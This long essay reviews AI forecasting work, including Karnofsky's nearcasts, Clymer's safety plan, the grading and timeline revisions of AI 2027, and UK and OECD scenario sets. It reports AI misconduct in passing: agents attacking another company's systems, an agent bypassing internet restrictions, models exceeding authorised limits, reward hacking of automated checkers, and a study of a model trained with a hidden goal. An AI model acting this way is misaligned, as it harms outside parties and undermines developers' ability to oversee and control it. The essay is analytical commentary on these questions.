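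Developers have since put substantial computing power into the later stages of training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reported using more than 10% as much computing power for these stages as for pretraining. xAI (2025), announcing *Grok 4*, reported using reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Much of the reward now comes from programs that check whether code runs or an answer is correct. Flattery is less likely to work on such a program than on a person, but the program checks only the result, and an AI can find loopholes in it. One of Karnofsky's reasons for hoping that human-level AI might be easy to align is therefore weaker than when he gave it.

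**Opacity.** Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models reached its answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

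This is better than Karnofsky's scenario requires, and it provides some of the evidence that the worried employee in the scenario wanted. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a hidden goal that developers gave a model may be easier to detect than one the model developed on its own. A company that could explain a quarter of its AI's answers would also still have to decide whether to trust the rest.

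**The lead.** Kokotajlo's informal poll suggested that the leading company would be about three months ahead and would spend one of those months on safety. Karnofsky assumed a lead of at least six months. The poll is weak evidence, but most of Karnofsky's advice depends on Magma's lead. In the example with invented numbers above, waiting was the best choice because a rival had only a 10% chance of deploying first. If that chance rises above about 82%, Magma does better to deploy at once, even though its AI is then twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

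**Willingness to pause.** In the failure story, the employees' argument ends with the company going full speed ahead. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pausing some of their training. OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked another company's systems in July (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). It then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

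After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would halt all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also dropped the planned October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The companies made these costly decisions voluntarily. Karnofsky's failure story underestimated how much a visible incident could change the behaviour of a company that was competing hard.

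The story was more accurate about why a company would resist a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Karnofsky's optimistic employee gives the same reason for refusing to slow down. The summer's pauses also followed incidents that people noticed, while in the failure story the dangerous period begins when the incidents stop.

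**IAIA.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

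Evaluators inside the companies could do part of IAIA's work in phase 1. With a company's permission, as in Karnofsky's nonprofit version of IAIA, they could learn how close its project is to dangerous AI and whether its safety work is adequate. But they will see only the companies that invite them. To do all of IAIA's work, they would need to see every major project, including those in other countries, and governments would need to act on their recommendations. In 2022 Karnofsky advised preparing for such a body by working out how to monitor projects and training people to do it, without yet pushing for a regulator. The promise of evaluators makes that preparation more useful, since somebody now has to decide what they should look for.

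### Clymer's plan and the value of repetition

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer wrote another plan for a company called Magma. This is close to the repetition that Karnofsky recommended, though by a different author. Clymer assumes that AI better than the top human experts will arrive within three years. His Magma's only objective is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI or by people using it.

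Clymer's plan ends in one of three ways. Magma may build AI researchers that are at least as capable and trustworthy as its human staff, and hand the remaining work to them. The leading developers may agree on a long pause, which Clymer would prefer if achievable. Or Magma may give up its position at the frontier to free its resources for safety and show the world that its warnings are sincere.

Clymer wants Magma to advance at nearly full speed, with safety work slowing it by no more than about 5%, until AI makes research on AI software about three times as fast. He reasons that the models aren't yet dangerous enough for a delay to achieve much, and that a company that falls behind loses influence over what comes later. Most of the safety budget goes into preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building security strong enough to withstand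 a hostile state. Work on security has to start early because it requires help from government agencies, which can't be arranged in the final weeks.

Both plans treat security as urgent, call for companies to publish evidence of danger, and rely on early AIs to help align later ones. They differ on timing. Karnofsky's Magma has a comfortable lead and uses it to work on safety before deploying anything transformative. Clymer's Magma expects most safety research to happen in a short burst near the end. He calculates that if AI makes that research ten times as fast for eight months, the company gets more than six years' worth of progress.

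This would partly make up for the short lead suggested by Kokotajlo's poll. One month of safety work at ten times the usual speed equals ten months of ordinary work, which falls within Karnofsky's range. But the same AIs would speed up the rival's work, and human judges would have at most a month to check the results. Magma would also be trusting AIs to do safety research before it had established that they were safe.

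Clymer's threshold has already become hard to apply. If METR's autumn 2026 estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic measured the same thing as the threshold, a company in that position should still be advancing at nearly full speed. It could pause for two weeks, as OpenAI did, because that is just under 4% of a year, but not for three. Yet by then AI agents had already attacked an outside company. Clymer may be right that early models are too weak for slowing down to help much against takeover. But models can evidently do serious damage before a company reaches his threshold, and a company may need to stop simply to regain control of them.

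One reader of Clymer's plan thought that if the leading company announced that its AI was too dangerous to continue developing, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other important players would listen. The reader thought the same announcement from a company further back would probably have no effect, and was somewhat uncomfortable that this seems to be a reason to help a trustworthy company take the lead, so that it can stop once it is ahead. Karnofsky's case for a careful AI company leads to the same uncomfortable conclusion, and neither he nor Clymer says how to tell in advance whether the company will stop.

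Repeating the exercise has taught us less than Karnofsky hoped. Comparing the plans shows that the advice depends most on the assumed length of the lead, which people can gather evidence about. We can't tell from this whether Clymer changed the advice because the world had changed or because he already disagreed with Karnofsky. Their agreement on other points is only weak confirmation, because both work in the same small field and draw on many of the same ideas. A better test would be for Karnofsky to rewrite the 2022 nearcast assuming a three-month lead and 2026 training methods, and to say which of his recommendations he would withdraw.

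## AI 2027: a detailed scenario graded against events

Karnofsky put almost no dates in his nearcasts, so we can check their assumptions but not whether events are running ahead of them or behind. *AI 2027* can be checked in both ways because it gives dates and figures for much of what happens in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, and ten months later two of them graded the first part.

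The scenario follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company slightly ahead of its rivals. Co-author Scott Alexander summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what it could do in a cyberwar, and begins to treat the AI companies rather like defence contractors. China steals the leading American AI and nearly keeps pace, which sets off an arms race.

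### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played games), and collected comments from more than 100 people. They also published supporting research on the harder questions, including when AI will automate coding, how fast takeoff will be and what goals the AIs will have. Alexander joined as a volunteer to make the prose readable.

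A reader of Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, set out the argument behind the scenario, which is that AI companies are on track to fully automate research engineering within a few years, or that there is at least a 20% chance they are. People working without AI might then need about five more years to build an AI that can do all of AI research. If the automated engineers made research five times as fast, this would take one year. The reader considered the scenario "quite aggressive, but plausible".

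Unlike a nearcast, *AI 2027* predicts how transformative AI will arrive and makes no recommendations. Karnofsky gave Magma, the invented company in his nearcast, only the features that his advice depends on. OpenBrain, the invented company in *AI 2027*, has revenue, a valuation and a training run for its Agent-1 model that uses 200 times as much computation as GPT-4's, and readers can compare these figures with those of real companies.

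Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They still thought it worth attempting, for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan. They planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios, because people who commit to different scenarios in advance can find out later who was right.

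### The 2021 forerunner

*AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond, but by his own account he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

The 2021 story predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would improve performance by letting models compute longer before answering, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would sharply restrict chip exports. Alexander thought a reader who missed the publication date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. He listed three mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the export restrictions in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did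 so in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda, which didn't arrive.

In both dating mistakes, events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. This is mildly reassuring, because his critics mostly accuse him of expecting things too soon. But Alexander was Kokotajlo's co-author by the time he wrote this assessment, and there is also a selection effect. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and the scenario we still read is one that turned out well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he posted it, and in 2024 he left and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. A good forecast would be stronger evidence if we had picked the forecaster beforehand.

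### What "65% of the pace" means

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of AI progress with the scenario's. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events keep to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast. The overall multiplier was about 0.65.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
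| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run | keeps growing | probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's of February 2025 |

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% at the time of the prediction to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which on the simplest calculation is 19% of the predicted pace. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on the benchmark, but by less. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. However, they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

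The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got results between 58% and 66% by averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories. Across all individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They published both sets of figures and preferred the lower one.

Suppose a scenario makes eight predictions about computing power, all exactly on schedule, and one each about benchmarks and research speed, both at 40% of the predicted pace. The average over predictions is 88%, and the average over categories is 60%. The second figure is fairer because the eight predictions about computing power are largely one prediction made eight times. In the real grades, the average over predictions was also higher, which means the team did better in the categories where it made more predictions.

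Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the multiplier to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The same adjustment moves the end from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated a takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

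Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a meal, but few people would use them, while specialised coding agents quietly changed programmers' work. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of $500 million a year by September. The graders accepted "the spirit" of the claim that AIs would work like employees who take instructions over office chat, but they doubted that much of the work came through chat.

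### Who should hold the red pen

By July the pair thought 75% was closer to the truth, and in August Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures. More data had come in, and revenue had kept rising. But the August assessment also left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so it no longer counted the miss on SWE-bench, one of the worst in the set. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the rise from 65% to 75% or more a poor guide to how much the pace increased between the two gradings.

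The August post described several failures. *AI 2027* has a chapter for mid-2026 called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The graders hadn't heard of anything like it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security by then is good enough to stop criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The graders doubted that any real company could claim this after the summer's incidents with AI agents. The scenario's largest quantitative error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the graders wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. The scenario has the leading Chinese company about six months behind, close to the gap of about seven months that one comparison found.

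Second Thoughts, another newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks, data centres and other indirect measures of what AI does in practice. The measure most central to the scenario is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, and the graders estimated that it had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the graders replied that revenue is also evidence of practical use, and that it had since exceeded the scenario's projection.

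The answer is partly convincing, since customers don't pay billions for benchmark scores alone. But the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on AI helping to invent better AI, and AI could earn a great deal by answering customers' questions without doing that.

Uplift is also the most awkward measure for the authors to grade themselves on. Revenue and test scores come from outside sources, but nobody publishes an agreed figure for how much AI speeds up AI research, so the authors had to estimate it themselves. They marked themselves down, explaining that they had come to think uplift was lower in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario, so their starting estimate had been too high. They deserve credit for this, and for publishing a spreadsheet that lets others redo the grading. But they still chose the measures, the method of averaging and which predictions had expired, and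 an independent grader would have to revisit all three choices.

### The broken curve

The most detailed technical criticism was the blogger titotal's June 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The model starts from time horizons. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

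This assumption has a drastic consequence. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T and the one after that 0.81T, and the sum of the whole infinite series is only 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The time needed for n doublings is

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Suppose that AI can take over coding once its horizon reaches a working month, about 10,000 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes, it needs 9.4 doublings, which take about 31 months. Starting from 30 seconds, it needs 14.3 doublings, but they take only about 39 months. A starting horizon thirty times shorter therefore delays the result by only eight months. With a constant doubling time of five months, the delay would be two years. titotal complained that the shape of the curve mostly determined the forecast, and that the team had given little evidence for that shape. He also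 found that a curve the team had shown on a graph didn't match the model.

The team accepted that the graph was wrong. Actual time horizons in 2025 advanced at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the curve on the original graph, but at 1.04 of the pace of a central trajectory from the model as intended. The forecast was therefore either clearly wrong or very accurate, depending on whether we grade what the team published or what it meant to publish. I would hold a forecaster to what was published, because readers saw only that.

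The part of the model that calculates how much AI speeds up its own development also had a bug. One of the modellers posted corrected trajectories on a discussion thread, *tdko's Shortform*. These fitted the past much better than the original trajectories, but fitted GPT-5, which was released after the scenario, slightly worse.

Lifland's best defence is that he never fully trusted the model. Its central date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 because he correctly expected a new model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In saying so, however, he concedes titotal's main point, because a reader in 2025 would have taken the model as support for the story when its main builder expected a later date.

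### Moving dates

The title has caused the team a lot of trouble. 2027 was the most likely single year, but the median was later. When the project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was also 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. The rest of the team expected the explosion even later. Alexander told readers on the day of release to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures he could imagine would be slower, but few of the people who argued about the title seem to have noticed this.

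Kokotajlo's median then moved out for most of a year and back in again.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

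The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is a later, more demanding milestone, reached when the company would prefer its AIs working alone to the world's best human research team working without AI.

The move to later dates came with a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier and Lifland's by a similar amount.

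In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method simple enough to do by hand. It subtracts one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean an automated coder had arrived. On those estimates, the remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

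The method is very sensitive to its starting point. METR had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study that it thought was biased towards low numbers, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With a starting point of 1.04, almost nine doublings remain and the method gives a date of spring 2030. Anthropic's staff had reported a typical speed-up of four times. With that starting point and a doubling time of three and a half months, the method gives a date before the middle of 2027.

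Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue all gave dates similar to the one from grading *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. I think this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person supplied the inputs to all of the methods, and he and his colleagues admitted they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The three forecasters also differed far more than the methods did. Halstead's median for the automated coder was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of a date after October 2070.

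Since August, the authors have assumed in these forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. Only some of them had assumed this before, so the earlier medians in the table aren't strictly comparable. The forecasts are also now conditional, so if the companies pause for a year, a late arrival won't count against the forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

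On 10 November 2026 the team announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. The main reason was a report METR had published five days earlier.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

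Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (If progress is 90% faster than normal and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 72%.) *AI 2027* doesn't reach that level until five months later, so on this estimate AI's contribution to AI research, which had been well behind the scenario, was now ahead of it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

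Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027, and projecting employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs that reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because that rules out many of the runs in which AI improves fastest.

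All six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The six called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for which the project had already written a separate plan, *AI 2040*.

When a measurement falls in a range to which a model gave 4%, the world may be unusual, but the model or the measurement may also be wrong. If we take the 4% at face value, and assume METR would report such an acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, the probability that it is real after the report is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. Keeping only the runs that match the report means treating that 25% as 100%. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to think the old 4% was too low, and they list several ways the model might have gone wrong. With a better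 prior, the probability would be much higher than 25%, but still not close to certainty.

The measurement is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller figure too, its contribution is about 1.3-fold, much less alarming than 1.7. Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

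OpenAI published richer data about itself in the same month. Its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic may be pulling away, or it may have been catching up with the leaders, which is easier than leading.

Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that people who changed their minds only when METR confirmed Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal progress should have done so long before, because both companies had been describing it for months. If he is right, the sudden jump in November reflects how the forecasters handle evidence more than anything that happened that month.

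### Marcus on improbable stories

Soon after publication, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for large language models, objected that a story with so many uncertain steps is very unlikely to come true. He also argued that it serves the AI companies, because a frightening story about almost unlimited power advertises their technology.

The full scenario is improbable, but its central claim depends on only a few of the details. China could fail to steal a model, and OpenBrain could be two companies, without much effect on that claim. The claim requires AI to automate coding soon, to move quickly from coding to the rest of AI research, and to meet no serious obstacle on the way. Someone who gave these steps probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones, would give the central claim a 21% chance. Marcus would choose lower numbers,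 and he may be right to. People can investigate these three steps, and the number of plot twists in the scenario doesn't determine how likely they are.

His second objection, that the scenario works as advertising, is harder to dismiss. The authors plainly didn't intend to advertise anything, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI after a public quarrel and the race ending goes very badly for humanity. But whatever their motives, a reader can conclude from the story that superintelligence is close, that whoever has it first will be dominant, and that investing would be wise.

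### Naam on real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, accepts that AI is improving fast on benchmarks but argues that this is weak evidence of how well it does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks their own researchers gave to AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times too long.

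Some of this gap comes from how the two kinds of task are timed. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had warned that real work might lag well behind benchmarks. With exponential growth, a constant gap also amounts to only a short delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real tasks reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months.

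Naam replies that the gap isn't constant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the doublings that were supposed to close the gap won't come on time. I think this is the best empirical argument against the team's dates. But it rests on a few months of data from one company, and people change what they ask of an AI as it gets better. If researchers hand over messier work each month, the success rate can stall even while the AI improves.

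Naam and METR could also both be right. A company might do research much faster by giving AI thousands of 15-minute tasks while people decide what to do next. It would still lack the AI that the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on, which can run the research by itself. But Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano analyzed the acceleration and attributed much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, AI contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks.

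### The vice president reads it

*AI 2027* quickly found readers in Washington. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read it. Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, asked whether the government could pause AI development if the danger became clear. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped AI 2027 would start a wide conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and it reached Vice President Vance within two months, which very few forecasts do. But the characters in the scenario keep racing because they share Vance's worry about China. A scenario that persuades an official that the technology is decisive can also make him more reluctant to slow down. Karnofsky expected governments in general to react this way, and Marcus had a similar worry about investors.

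By autumn 2026 the politics differed from the scenario in *AI 2027*, in a way its authors might have welcomed. Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump did not. It would be hard to show that *AI 2027* had much to do with this, since the companies had just seen their own agents break into other people's computers.

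### What good marks in 2025 and 2026 can tell us about 2027

Kokotajlo treats the scenario as a way to track progress. The method is to write down a detailed trajectory, check later whether events are roughly following it, and then move the rest of the story earlier or later to match the observed speed. This works well as long as the same causes are at work throughout, because later events will then probably be early or late by a similar amount.

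In *AI 2027*, progress up to 2026 comes mostly from more computing power and more human researchers, but in 2027 it comes increasingly from AI. We can use a multiplier of 0.65 measured in the first period to estimate roughly when the second might begin. Lifland and Kokotajlo also stretched the takeoff by the same factor, from one year to about a year and a half, but nothing in the 2025 data supports doing so. Once AI is doing the research, the speed of progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and benchmark scores from 2025 provide little evidence about that.

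Early success also does little to distinguish the scenario from its rivals. Many people who don't expect an intelligence explosion would have predicted better coding agents, rising revenue and bigger data centres. Suppose someone who expects an intelligence explosion gave the events of 2025 and early 2026 a 60% chance, and someone who doesn't gave them 50%. A reader who began at even odds should now put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 55%. The early success is stronger evidence that the authors can extrapolate trends and notice which ones matter than that their conclusion is right.

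Predictions on which the two sides disagree are much more informative. The most useful is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which METR tried to measure. A sceptic about takeoff would expect the figure to stay low or level off, while *AI 2027* predicts that it will climb steeply through 2027. Unfortunately, the authors first overestimated this figure, and Anthropic has redacted the best evidence on it. A second and third measurement, with the data published, would test the scenario better than another full round of grading.

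Some of the story will still be impossible to grade even then. We can't infer from the grades so far whether AIs will acquire goals that their developers didn't intend, or whether officials will step in when it matters. The two endings follow the same events through 2025 and 2026, so a perfect score for those years wouldn't favour one over the other.

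## Sets of scenarios, recommended plans and role-played exercises

*AI 2027* follows one path until its two endings, so people can check its predictions against events. A civil servant planning training schemes or power stations needs a policy that works in whichever future arrives, and the government will have spent the money by the time anyone has checked the forecasts. Planners in this position usually write several scenarios without saying how likely any of them is.

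One reason to write several scenarios is that people rely too heavily on the first estimate they hear. The Washington think tank Brookings (2020) warns that this "anchoring" is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. The reason for leaving out probabilities depends on how planners build the set.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The method grew out of the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, which advised the US Air Force, wrote imaginary sequences of events leading into and through a nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no record to extrapolate from. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener explained that such scenarios draw attention to causes and to the moments when somebody has to decide.

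Pierre Wack adapted the method for business at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. His first scenarios mostly combined the obvious uncertainties, and by his own later account Shell's managers could do little with them. He then began to separate what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen, as a flood downstream is within days of heavy rain in the upper Ganges valley. In the oil market, he saw that some exporting countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which left them little reason to keep pumping more for the West. A steep price rise was coming, though nobody could say when. It came in late 1973, and Shell had already considered it. The story made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence for the method because we remember it for having gone well.

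Planners in this tradition start by listing the driving forces behind whatever they care about. They set aside the forces whose direction is already clear and look among the rest for critical uncertainties, which matter a great deal and could go either way. They combine the possible outcomes of these uncertainties into a few contrasting futures, write a story for each, and list early signs that would show which one is approaching.

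CFG, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios around two uncertainties: whether progress becomes rapid through automated AI research or levels off, and whether a single actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. It wrote five core scenarios, each with two endings.

### Five futures for the British government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The office first built a set of scenarios in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it and how countries treat one another. For each uncertainty, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes by 2030.

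Five questions with two answers each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office checked every pair of outcomes from different questions and discarded any combination containing a pair that made no sense. This is quick because there are only 40 pairs, and each impossible pair rules out eight combinations. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

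For the 2026 edition, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from its adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It also scored each of the six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The office again wrote stories for five of them.

| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, and defences contain most harms |
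| Open Frontier | The same | Many companies and countries compete, and malicious use spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and people keep control of most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AIs conceal their goals |

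The office leaves British policy out of the scenarios so that departments can add a policy and ask how it would do in each.

It also doesn't assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It argues that under deep uncertainty we don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation won't fix this. Probabilities would also be hard to define because the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%, and "the chance of Open Frontier" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how much of that scenario has to come true.

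A department eventually has to consider how likely each scenario is, though. Suppose a retraining programme works in four scenarios and is useless in Take-Off. If Take-Off has a 2% chance, the programme is probably still worth funding, but at 40% the department needs something else as well. Officials who give all five scenarios equal weight have in effect chosen 20%, a figure that comes only from how the office selected its scenarios. The office added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with opportunities, which is a sensible reason to include it but isn't evidence that it will happen.

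The stories do suggest signs that would help a minister tell the two slow scenarios apart. One is the cause of the slowdown. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power, while in Slow Burn existing designs and specialised data also reach their limits. Another is how well defenders cope with cyberattacks, since they mostly keep up in Slow Burn but mostly fall behind in Open Frontier. A market correction in 2028 wouldn't help, because both scenarios include one. Both also include a narrower gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

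None of the office's five scenarios combines extremely capable AI with a society that it has barely changed. The office generally assumes that more capable AI spreads further through the economy, though it admits that capability and adoption may not rise together. Karnofsky's Magma scenario and Forethought's silent intelligence explosion both describe a world with very capable AI and little social change. A department could therefore test a policy against all five scenarios without testing it against the future that nearcasting starts from.

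The fastest scenario, Take-Off, may also be too slow. In it, AI surpasses experts at nearly everything from 2029, while the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to outdo the best human research teams in 2027. These forecasters could easily be wrong, but the office says its scenarios should stretch policymakers' thinking, so the range ought to include a future that several serious forecasters consider likely.

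Another official set of scenarios varies much less. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four rates of AI progress, from stalled to accelerating. Varying only the rate of progress makes it easier to tell which scenario we are in, but a department worried about jobs or cyberattacks has to work out the consequences for those itself.

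### Asking for a story in which the policy works

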